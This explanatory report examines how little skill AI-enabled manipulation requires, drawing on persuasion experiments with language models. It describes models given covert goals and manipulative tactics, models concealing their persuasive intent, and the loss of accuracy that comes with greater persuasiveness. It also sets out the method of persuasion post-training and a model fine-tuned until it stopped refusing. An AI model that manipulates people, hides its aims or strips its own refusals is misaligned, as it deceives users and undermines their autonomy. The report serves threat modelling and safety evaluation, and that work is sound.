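# How little skill AI-enabled manipulation takes, and what that means for misuse threat models

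## Skill floors, manipulation and misuse threat models: the basic ideas

AI-enabled manipulation means using an AI system to change what people believe or do by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. Most of the concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they can write fluent messages and hold long conversations on almost any subject. Using one takes little more than typing a request in ordinary language, so someone who wants to cheat a pensioner or sway an election may need less expertise than before. The size of that reduction matters to AI developers and governments, who decide which safeguards a model needs partly by asking who could do harm with it.

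### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Definitions in this field vary. Google DeepMind uses the one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through threats or incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

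Persuasion covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

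An adviser who shows a retired woman that another savings account charges lower fees is using rational persuasion. A caller who exploits her guilt about leaving nothing to her grandchildren is manipulating her, even if everything he says is true. If he also pretends to work for her bank, that is deception, and if he threatens to hurt her, that is coercion.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming a client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. As a result, most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, which includes manipulation. A model can produce the same change in questionnaire answers whether it uses accurate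 facts or invented ones.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the method itself, because manipulation damages a person's autonomy whether or not it works. Outcome harm is what results, such as lost money or an injury. Either can occur without the other. Frightening a smoker with false claims may lead him to quit, which is good for his lungs, but it still harms his autonomy. Honest advice can also lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows a sensible suggestion to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

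*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) adopted this definition and turned the two harms into two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. The paper calls this "persuasive" efficacy because a participant who changes her mind may have responded to honest arguments in the same conversation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the two measurements as how often the AI tries such tactics and whether it succeeds in changing minds.

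### What a misuse threat model contains

Misuse, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define it, occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes. The adversary is the human. (Where the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, they speak of misalignment.)

A threat model is a structured account of how such misuse could happen. It specifies an actor, the actor's skill and other resources, the kind of access to a model, the steps from first request to final harm, and the size of that harm. For a simple fraud, the entries might be a lone criminal with no technical training, a free chatbot account, a series of messages that win a stranger's trust, a bank transfer, and the loss of one household's savings. Changing any entry changes the risk. If the same criminal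 has a list of ten thousand phone numbers, the harm grows even though the model is the same.

Skill has been central to these accounts partly because far more people lack a given expertise than have it, so a tool that replaces the expertise enlarges the pool of possible attackers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) lists this "broadened attacker base" among the factors that determine how much damage a new capability does. Skill has also been central because much of what a biological weapons programme needs is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through laboratory work and cannot get from documents. Scholars of such programmes regard it as a binding constraint. If a model could replace that experience, one of the main historical barriers would weaken.

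Users' skill also determines what they use the model for. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an expert needs only marginal help from an AI system, whereas a novice may depend on it for steps that an expert finds routine. An answer that is worthless to an expert can therefore be decisive for a novice.

Developers therefore include attackers' skill in their safety policies, though unevenly. It helps set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers using weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks in twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and OpenAI's to novices with a basic relevant technical background. The start-up Magic described a talented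 computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars. Other policies use phrases such as "low-skilled" without explaining them, and several don't describe an attacker.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a model's protections are good enough, uses tighter definitions. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if it involves more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. These definitions reasonably describe an amateur trying to make a pathogen, but they fit manipulation less well, since they would exclude a person who spends one afternoon sending fraudulent messages.

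Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The first two are different kinds of skill. Technical sophistication is skill in handling the model. The lowest tier is typing prompts into an existing interface; higher tiers include running a model on one's own machines, building software around it and altering its internal parameters. Domain knowledge is about the harm itself. A practised con artist may have a great deal of domain knowledge and no technical sophistication, and a machine-learning engineer may be the reverse.

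### Uplift, elicitation, floor and ceiling

Uplift is how much more an actor succeeds with AI than the same actor would with other tools. A criminal who already has a proven script therefore gains less from a chatbot than one who has to write a script from scratch, even if the chatbot writes the same message for both.

Organisations use the term "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human performance. The guidelines also explain why a claim of uplift needs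 a randomised trial. People who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or more able, so comparing them with people who do not would credit the model with their advantages. Assigning access randomly removes that difference, provided the group without access does not use AI anyway.

Elicitation is whatever someone does to bring out a capability that a model has. The least demanding form is plain prompting, which means giving short instructions in ordinary language, with no training, special tools or technical knowledge. The most demanding is persuasion post-training, in which engineers either train a model further to make it more persuasive or train a second model to score its draft replies and send only the most promising one. Training the model itself is easiest when it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run or modify it.

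Safety testers usually favour strong elicitation. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's testers, so they would give the testers extra advantages. OpenAI's policy, in Zhang's account, is to approximate the high end of what attackers would achieve. Such tests measure the most a model can do. Finding out how little effort is enough requires tests with short prompts and untrained users instead.

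The skill floor is the least expertise a user needs to cause a given harmful effect with AI. The skill ceiling is the largest effect that an expert, well-resourced user can cause with the same AI. Sandbrink (2023) drew an early version of this contrast for biology in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He argued that language models would mainly lower barriers for non-experts, while specialised biological design tools would extend what sophisticated actors could do. Together, he argued, the two might raise the ceiling of harm and make it widely accessible.

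The ceiling can't be inferred from a low floor alone. Suppose a fraudster with no training asks a chatbot to write as a lonely widower, pastes its replies into a dating app, and after a month persuades one person to send £500. The floor for that effect is very low. An organised group with programmers, stolen personal data and years of experience might use the same chatbot to take £500,000 from each victim, or it might find that its expertise adds almost nothing and that the method still yields about £500. The fraudster's success is compatible with either outcome. It also doesn't establish the floor for a different harm. Tricking a company's finance department into a large transfer may take knowledge of invoices and approval rules that the fraudster lacks, which is why the definition refers to a *stated* effect.

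### Three skills between an instruction and a harm

The skill floor for manipulation is also a compound of at least three requirements.

A user must first get the model to attempt manipulation. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so this may take anything from a direct instruction to a jailbreak (a way of wording or disguising a request that defeats the model's safeguards). *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests this step alone. One AI model plays the persuader, another plays the person being persuaded, and an automated judge records whether the persuader tries. This gives an attempt rate, the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade in the direction it was told to, whether or not it succeeds.

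The attempt must then succeed, which takes knowledge of which arguments, tone or tactics influence people, and any technical skill needed to make a model better at using them. A capable model may supply all of this without being asked, in which case the user needs no such expertise.

Finally, delivery means reaching a target, holding their attention and turning influence into the intended result. Political scientists have long treated this as a separate problem. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow a two-step account from 1992 in which a voter must receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. They criticise research on language models for concentrating on acceptance. For a fraudster, delivery also requires things such as a phone number that looks genuine and an account the victim can pay into.

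The same person may find one of the three requirements easy to meet and another hard. An amateur who wants to shift a national vote may get persuasive text from a one-sentence prompt but have nobody to show it to. The owner of a popular companion app is in the opposite position, with thousands of people already chatting on the app every evening. A recruiter for a violent group may have willing listeners but a model that refuses to help. Lowering one requirement does little for someone who can't meet another, so anyone who claims that manipulation "takes no skill" needs to specify which of the three they mean.

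### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical design. Participants rate their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, talk with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statements again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the first group's average final score minus the control group's, statistically adjusted for each person's starting score.

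The control group matters because opinions drift and because answering a question twice can change the answer. If the groups finish at 54 and 46, the conversation moved opinion by 8 points, regardless of how much each group's score changed along the way.

Researchers often report those 8 points as "8 percentage points". On a 0 to 100 scale, this means that people moved 8 points on average, not that 8 in every 100 switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 8, or a tenth of them by 80 and the rest not at all. Other studies use percentage points for the share of people who support a policy, and the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable. For instance, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recoded one question as an imaginary ballot, counting support as a vote in favour and neutrality or opposition as a vote against.

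Studies that use different scales can be compared by expressing their results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale, a shift of 8 points is 8/25, or 0.32 standard deviations. The same shift is larger in these units when people already agree with one another than when they are divided.

Akbulut and colleagues use odds ratios instead. They check whether each participant moved to the other side of the midpoint, or further out on the same side, and compare the odds with those in a control group. If 20% of the control group changes sides, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, which means 33% change sides, not 40%. Their control group read slanted information on cards, so the comparison measures what the model adds to one-sided reading material. Comparing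 with a control group that sees no persuasion measures the whole effect of the conversation, which is usually larger.

Evaluations also define success differently. Some have asked raters how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on such impressions to assess its o1 model, because a text can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. Changed attitudes may not lead to changed behaviour either, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures petition signing separately from opinion, and Akbulut and colleagues ask participants to commit part of their bonus payment.

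Survey experiments also provide two of the things that a misuser would have to supply, willing participants and instructions for the model. They pay people to take part, so, as Velez and colleagues stress, they measure persuasion only once a conversation is under way and don't test delivery. An uplift trial in biology randomly assigns AI to the person standing in for the attacker, whereas a persuasion experiment randomly assigns the conversation to the target. Because the researchers write the model's instructions, nobody in a persuasion experiment plays the unskilled user, whose chances have to be inferred from how simple the instructions were.

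## What a one-line prompt achieves and what specialised training adds

The best evidence on how simple those instructions can be comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They varied the instructions, the model, its training and the personal information it received about each participant, so their results allow a rough comparison between what someone can achieve by typing a single sentence and what a team of engineers can achieve with a research budget.

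Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and developers have released several generations since. The differences between methods are therefore more useful today than the absolute size of any effect, though even those differences may not hold for newer models.

### Three experiments with British adults

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, recruiting British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once because they joined more than one experiment; 42,357 different people took part.

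Participants rated three statements about a policy before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and explained their initial view in writing. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The first experiment compared 13 models, the smallest with half a billion parameters. The second tested ways of training models to persuade, and the third focused on leading commercial models. Altogether, the experiments used 19 models to argue for 707 positions, one of which was that Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

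The researchers also tested a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more, so someone who can only paste a chatbot's text into an email loses about a third of the conversation's effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### One line against a paragraph of advice

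Every persuasive conversation started from the same few sentences of instruction. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned position without revealing that it was trying to persuade, and to begin by saying hello. They then added one of eight strategies at random. The shortest was a one-line instruction to "be as persuasive as you can".

Six of the others were paragraphs of advice based on research into persuasion or on political practice:

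- **Information:** lead with the strongest evidence, preferably facts the person is unlikely to know.
- **Debate:** argue like a professional advocate and rebut every objection.
- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar people, already agree.
- **Storytelling:** use personal experiences and narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's own values.
- **Deep canvassing:** ask questions and listen at length before offering any argument.

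The last strategy, "mega", described all six and let the model mix them.

The one-line prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points on average, and the information prompt moved it by 10.60, or 27% more. The mega and debate prompts each added a little over a point to the one-line result. Norms and storytelling made no difference. Moral reframing reduced the effect by 0.8 points and deep canvassing by 1.5, although human campaigners have used the latter successfully on doorsteps. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such techniques may work badly only when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find AI less empathetic.

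These results give an amateur little reason to study persuasion before writing a prompt. Someone who had read about deep canvassing and carefully described it to the model would have done worse than someone who wrote one line. The information prompt did help, but it is a paragraph of ordinary English, and the researchers published it in full.

Its advantage may also depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to four models that were available in August 2025, and compared it with a plain request to persuade. Their 12,988 participants discussed either college tuition fees for illegal immigrants or the minimum wage. With the plain request, the share of people who took the chatbot's side was 21.0 percentage points higher than in a control group on immigration, and 13.3 points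 higher on the minimum wage. With the information prompt, the figures were 19.6 and 13.9, so neither prompt was clearly better. (These are shares of people, so they can't be set beside the 8.34 and 10.60 above.)

The average hides a large drop for GPT-4.1. The information prompt reduced that model's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while it made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 more persuasive by less than two points each. Chen and colleagues tested two issues and Hackenburg and colleagues tested hundreds, so the newer result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it does mean a user can't assume that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive will do the same for another.

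### How close plain prompting comes to the best result

To estimate what a determined expert could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation in their data would be, based on the AI model, prompt, personalisation and training. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, opinion actually moved by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had disagreed with the position at the start, it moved by 26.1 points.

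By this measure, the one-line prompt achieved about 52% of the best result (8.34 / 15.9) and the information prompt about 67% (10.60 / 15.9). This comparison is too rough to show that expertise supplies the remaining third. The 8.34 and 10.60 are averages over weak and strong models, including one that moved opinion by only 1.2 points. They also include some conversations with models that the researchers had post-trained for persuasion. The 15.9 comes from the conditions that looked most persuasive, which favours the strongest models.

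Choosing a stronger model takes no skill, since a user picks it from a menu or pays for a subscription. A fairer comparison gives an expert and a non-expert the same good model and measures how much the expert adds. The supplementary data allow part of that comparison.

| What the user does | Opinion shift (points) | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt, average of all models | 8.3 | 52% |
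| Information prompt, average of all models | 10.6 | 67% |
| Information prompt with GPT-4o (March 2025) | 15.4 | 97% |
| Information prompt with GPT-4.5 | 15.5 | 98% |
| Best combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training | 15.9 | 100% |

The two figures for named models slightly overstate what an amateur could achieve with a prompt alone, because about half of those conversations used persuasion post-training. On average, that training added 1.0 points to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 1.3 to GPT-4.5. If it added the same amount under the information prompt, removing it would leave both models at about 14.9 points, or 94% of the best result. About half of the conversations also used personalisation, and removing that would lower the figure a little further. The gap is still small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 15.4 runs from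 14.0 to 16.7, which includes the best result of 15.9.

The 15.9 figure is the best result among the combinations that one research team tested. A better-funded group might find something stronger, so the figure doesn't establish a skill ceiling. The data support the narrower conclusion that most of the apparent gap between the amateur and the expert in this study came from the choice of model.

### How persuasion post-training works

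Persuasion post-training is the part of the study that required real technical expertise. The more successful version left the persuading model as it was and added a second model to choose between its draft replies. Hackenburg and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with each participant's ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after its first turn, its second turn and so on, which gave them many partial conversations whose eventual result they already knew.
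3. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict that result from the partial conversation. This copy was the scoring model. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message, so that it would not simply memorise quirks of the data.
4. In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies after each message from a participant. The scoring model rated them all, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

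The process repeated at every turn, so each reply was the best of a dozen or more guesses about what would work on that person at that moment.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which a model learns to imitate good examples. They trained open-weight models on about 9,000 conversations in which participants' opinions moved much further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. This added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

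The scoring model worked much better on open-weight models. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. An open-weight model with 405 billion parameters went from 7.6 to 9.8.

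On commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so having the scoring model pick the best of twenty drafts helps less.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could use these methods to build highly persuasive systems outside the control of the large developers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite demonstrate it. The small model became persuasive with the help of a trained copy of GPT-4o, which chose its replies. Anyone with access to that copy could have asked GPT-4o to do the persuading directly. Someone who wanted to misuse these methods without relying on OpenAI would have to train an open-weight model to choose the replies, and that model might predict people's reactions less well.

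The training data are a further obstacle. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations amount to more than 8,000 hours of people's time, and every participant also has to complete questionnaires before and after. The researchers have not released the conversations, for privacy reasons, so a misuser would need to collect their own, which takes money and organisation as much as technical skill. But only one group needs to do this. If somebody published a good scoring model, others could download it and would need only enough skill to connect it to a chatbot.

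Research from 2026 suggests two ways training might become cheaper, though neither is well established. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) obtained a gain from supervised fine-tuning, the method that had failed in the earlier study. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that somebody had already altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it stopped refusing altogether. They then trained it on a public set of persuasive arguments released by Anthropic. In an experiment with 835 Americans, who read texts rather than conversing with the model, training on these arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Then training the model to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones added nothing measurable.

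This result would be important if it held up, because a public dataset costs nothing and the training needs only modest hardware. But there are good reasons for caution. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain against the model they had trained on conspiracy websites, which may have written poorly. They did not test the same small model with a simple prompt, so the persuasive training may partly have repaired damage from the previous stage. They also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.1 points that GPT-4o's short messages achieved in the British study. They did not register their analysis in advance.

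The other possibility is to replace paid participants with simulated ones. Researchers have mostly done this by asking an ordinary language model to play the person being persuaded. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared such simulations with how real people's beliefs changed from turn to turn, and found them a poor match. The simulations scored 64 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A simulator built on an explicit model of how people update their beliefs scored 81. If a scoring model trained on simulated people of that quality also worked on real ones, the most expensive step would largely disappear. But building such a simulator is specialist work, and somebody still has to check the result on humans.

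### Larger models and personal data

Besides training, an expert with money might seek an advantage by using a larger model or collecting information about each target. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of both.

The researchers measured a model's scale by the computation used in its initial training. Across all the models, ten times as much computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The relationship was clearest among open-weight models that they had given identical conversational training, where the increase was 1.8 points. They found no reliable relationship among the models that companies had trained in their own ways.

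Two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the one from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. That exceeds the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI had changed something in the later stages of training, and outsiders can't tell what. A routine update may therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without an unskilled user learning or doing anything.

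Personalisation had a smaller effect. The researchers gave the model each participant's initial rating and written explanation. In later experiments they added details such as age, education, party and ideology, and they also built personal information into both kinds of persuasion post-training. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and every version added less than one point. A campaign that bought or stole detailed voter profiles would therefore have gained little from giving them to the model, at least for arguments about policy. The profiles might still help the campaign decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

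### Why factual claims matter

The methods that increased persuasion all led the model to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count every statement that a fact-checker could verify, and found 466,769 in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. Opinion also usually moved further where more participants agreed that they had "learned a lot".

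The third experiment shows the pattern for individual models. Each cell in this table gives the average for the seven other prompts, followed by the figure for the information prompt.

| Model | Opinion shift (points) | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
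| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made far more claims than GPT-4.5 but moved opinion less. In the same experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the one-line prompt but was slightly less persuasive. The content of the claims must matter too, since learning that many neighbours support a policy is different from learning what it would cost. The researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that changes the number of claims also changes other features of the conversation.

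If relevant facts account for much of the persuasion, that helps to explain why amateurs do so well. A human campaigner would need days of reading to find twenty relevant facts about rail investment, and more reading to find twenty about prison reform. A chatbot supplies them within seconds on either subject. The user doesn't need to know the topic or work out which fact answers the objection someone has just raised.

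### Less accurate as well as more persuasive

The last column of the table shows the loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. But all four models in the third experiment became less accurate when the researchers asked them for information, and the three newer ones declined the most. Grok-3 made more inaccurate claims than accurate ones.

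The same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared elsewhere in the study. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but a much larger share of its claims were inaccurate. The scoring model made open-weight models more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning made those models 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive. In the 500 conversations behind the 15.9-point estimate, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

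The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one open-weight model that it could make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, in the wider data, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers lean towards the view that the errors are a by-product, which would make sense if a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

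For misuse, inaccuracy that arises as a by-product of persuasion matters almost as much as deliberate lying. When a user asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 38% of its claims were inaccurate. Because the user did not have to invent or request anything false, or even notice the errors, an honest campaigner could mislead thousands of people by accident.

### Where expertise still pays

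With the leading commercial models of early 2025, the most technically demanding method in the study added about one point of persuasiveness. Using the newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one added 3.5 points, and asking for facts and evidence added roughly two to five, depending on the model. Neither change requires technical skill. The user doesn't need to be a good persuader either, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has now beaten even specialists at persuasion.

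Expertise helps more when someone has to rely on a small open-weight model, perhaps to escape a company's refusals and monitoring. Persuasion post-training increased the small model's effect by half, but only to the level of a commercial model that anyone could use with a short prompt. The training is therefore useful mainly to people who can't or won't use the commercial model.

Skill in running experiments may be more useful than skill in training models. A campaign that tested its prompts on a few thousand people would have found that the information prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. An amateur who had read that facts work best would have used that prompt and lost a quarter of the effect. The amateur's safest choice would have been the plain request, which did about as well as the information prompt across the four models Chen and colleagues compared.

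The value of these gains also depends on the size of the audience. Someone who talks to a dozen people will never notice a one-point improvement. For a campaign that already moves a million people by 10 points each, the same improvement changes total opinion as much as reaching another 100,000 people would. Persuasion post-training is therefore most attractive to organisations that can already get large numbers of people into conversation.

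## Whether the user needs to know how to persuade or manipulate

A user with no engineering skill might still bring expertise in persuasion or manipulation to a chatbot. Con artists know which fears to play on, and good campaigners know how to handle a sceptical voter. If a model depends on its user for that knowledge, manipulation takes more skill than the success of one-line prompts suggests. The British experiments covered respectable campaign strategies, such as storytelling and deep canvassing, but did not establish whether a model becomes more effective when its user tells it to exploit guilt or fear.

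### Naming the tactics

Google DeepMind has tested this with Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as making the person prefer a riskier investment, and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. For the rest, Gemini had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

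In the policy studies, participants gave their views on a proposal such as live facial recognition, and could later sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial supply.

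Naming the tactics raised the share of Gemini's replies with at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations. The effect on participants was much smaller. The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Firmed up" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme.

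| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and named tactics | Significant difference between the two AI conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: firmed up | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: firmed up | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
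| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: firmed up | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

On nine of the twelve outcomes, the two AI conditions did not differ significantly. In finance, for example, talking to a model with a covert goal raised the share of people who changed sides from 35% to 62%, and naming the tactics added only 3 points.

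Despite those nine results, naming tactics may have helped slightly. The condition with named tactics did at least as well on every row of the table, but the studies were too small to confirm an advantage. A rough calculation puts the true effect on the share of people who changed sides on policy between a loss of 3 points and a gain of nearly 10. A gain of 10 points would matter to a large campaign, but not to someone trying to influence a few acquaintances.

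The exceptions also need interpretation. In finance, naming the tactics raised the share of people who firmed up their choice from 42% to 49%, on top of a large effect from the covert goal alone. In health, it raised the share who changed sides by 14 points. That looks like better evidence for the tactics, but the covert goal alone had done badly there. It was significantly worse than the cards at firming up people's preferences, and participants found that version of Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the version with named tactics.

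Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it follow its instructions closely, which would make its conversation dull. If so, the longer prompt may have helped just by giving the model more material. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health studies, where they were reviews from a focus group. Even when its prompt named tactics, Gemini beat the cards on only one of the four health outcomes. Still, a user whose short prompt fails on a sensitive subject might have to recognise the failure and write a more elaborate prompt, which takes some skill.

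Results differed more consistently between countries than between the two prompts. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign a petition, ask for an adviser or commit money. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the one in which people only read cards, so they don't show whether Gemini itself was more or less effective in India. Still, someone who copies a prompt that worked on British participants can't assume it will work the same way elsewhere.

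### Why more manipulation did not bring much more influence

Naming the tactics more than tripled Gemini's propensity to manipulate but barely changed its efficacy, possibly because some of the tactics it used most often were counterproductive. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move in the model's direction when a conversation included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

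These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, and they did not adjust these results for the number of correlations they examined. Identifying the tactics is also difficult. An AI judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human reviewers on only 57% of difficult ones. King, writing for Google DeepMind, says that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes but that this needs further research. For now, even a manipulator who knows the research has little evidence about which tactics to request.

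Participants experienced much more process harm (the harm that manipulation does even when it fails) when the prompt named tactics, although their decisions were often similar under both prompts. A safety test would therefore show a large difference between the two prompts if it only counted manipulative replies, but little difference if it only measured changed minds.

A smaller trial reached a similar result with a different model. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider imaginary dilemmas, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Some participants discussed their choices with a version of GPT-4o that had a hidden objective to steer them towards a harmful option. Others talked to a version with the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological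 literature.

Adding the list of strategies made no measurable difference. In the emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the assistant had only a hidden objective and 41.5% when it also had the strategies, compared with 12.8% for a neutral assistant. In the financial dilemmas, about 60% shifted with either manipulative version, and the paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%. The strategies may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% of the people who talked to the version with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the hidden objective.

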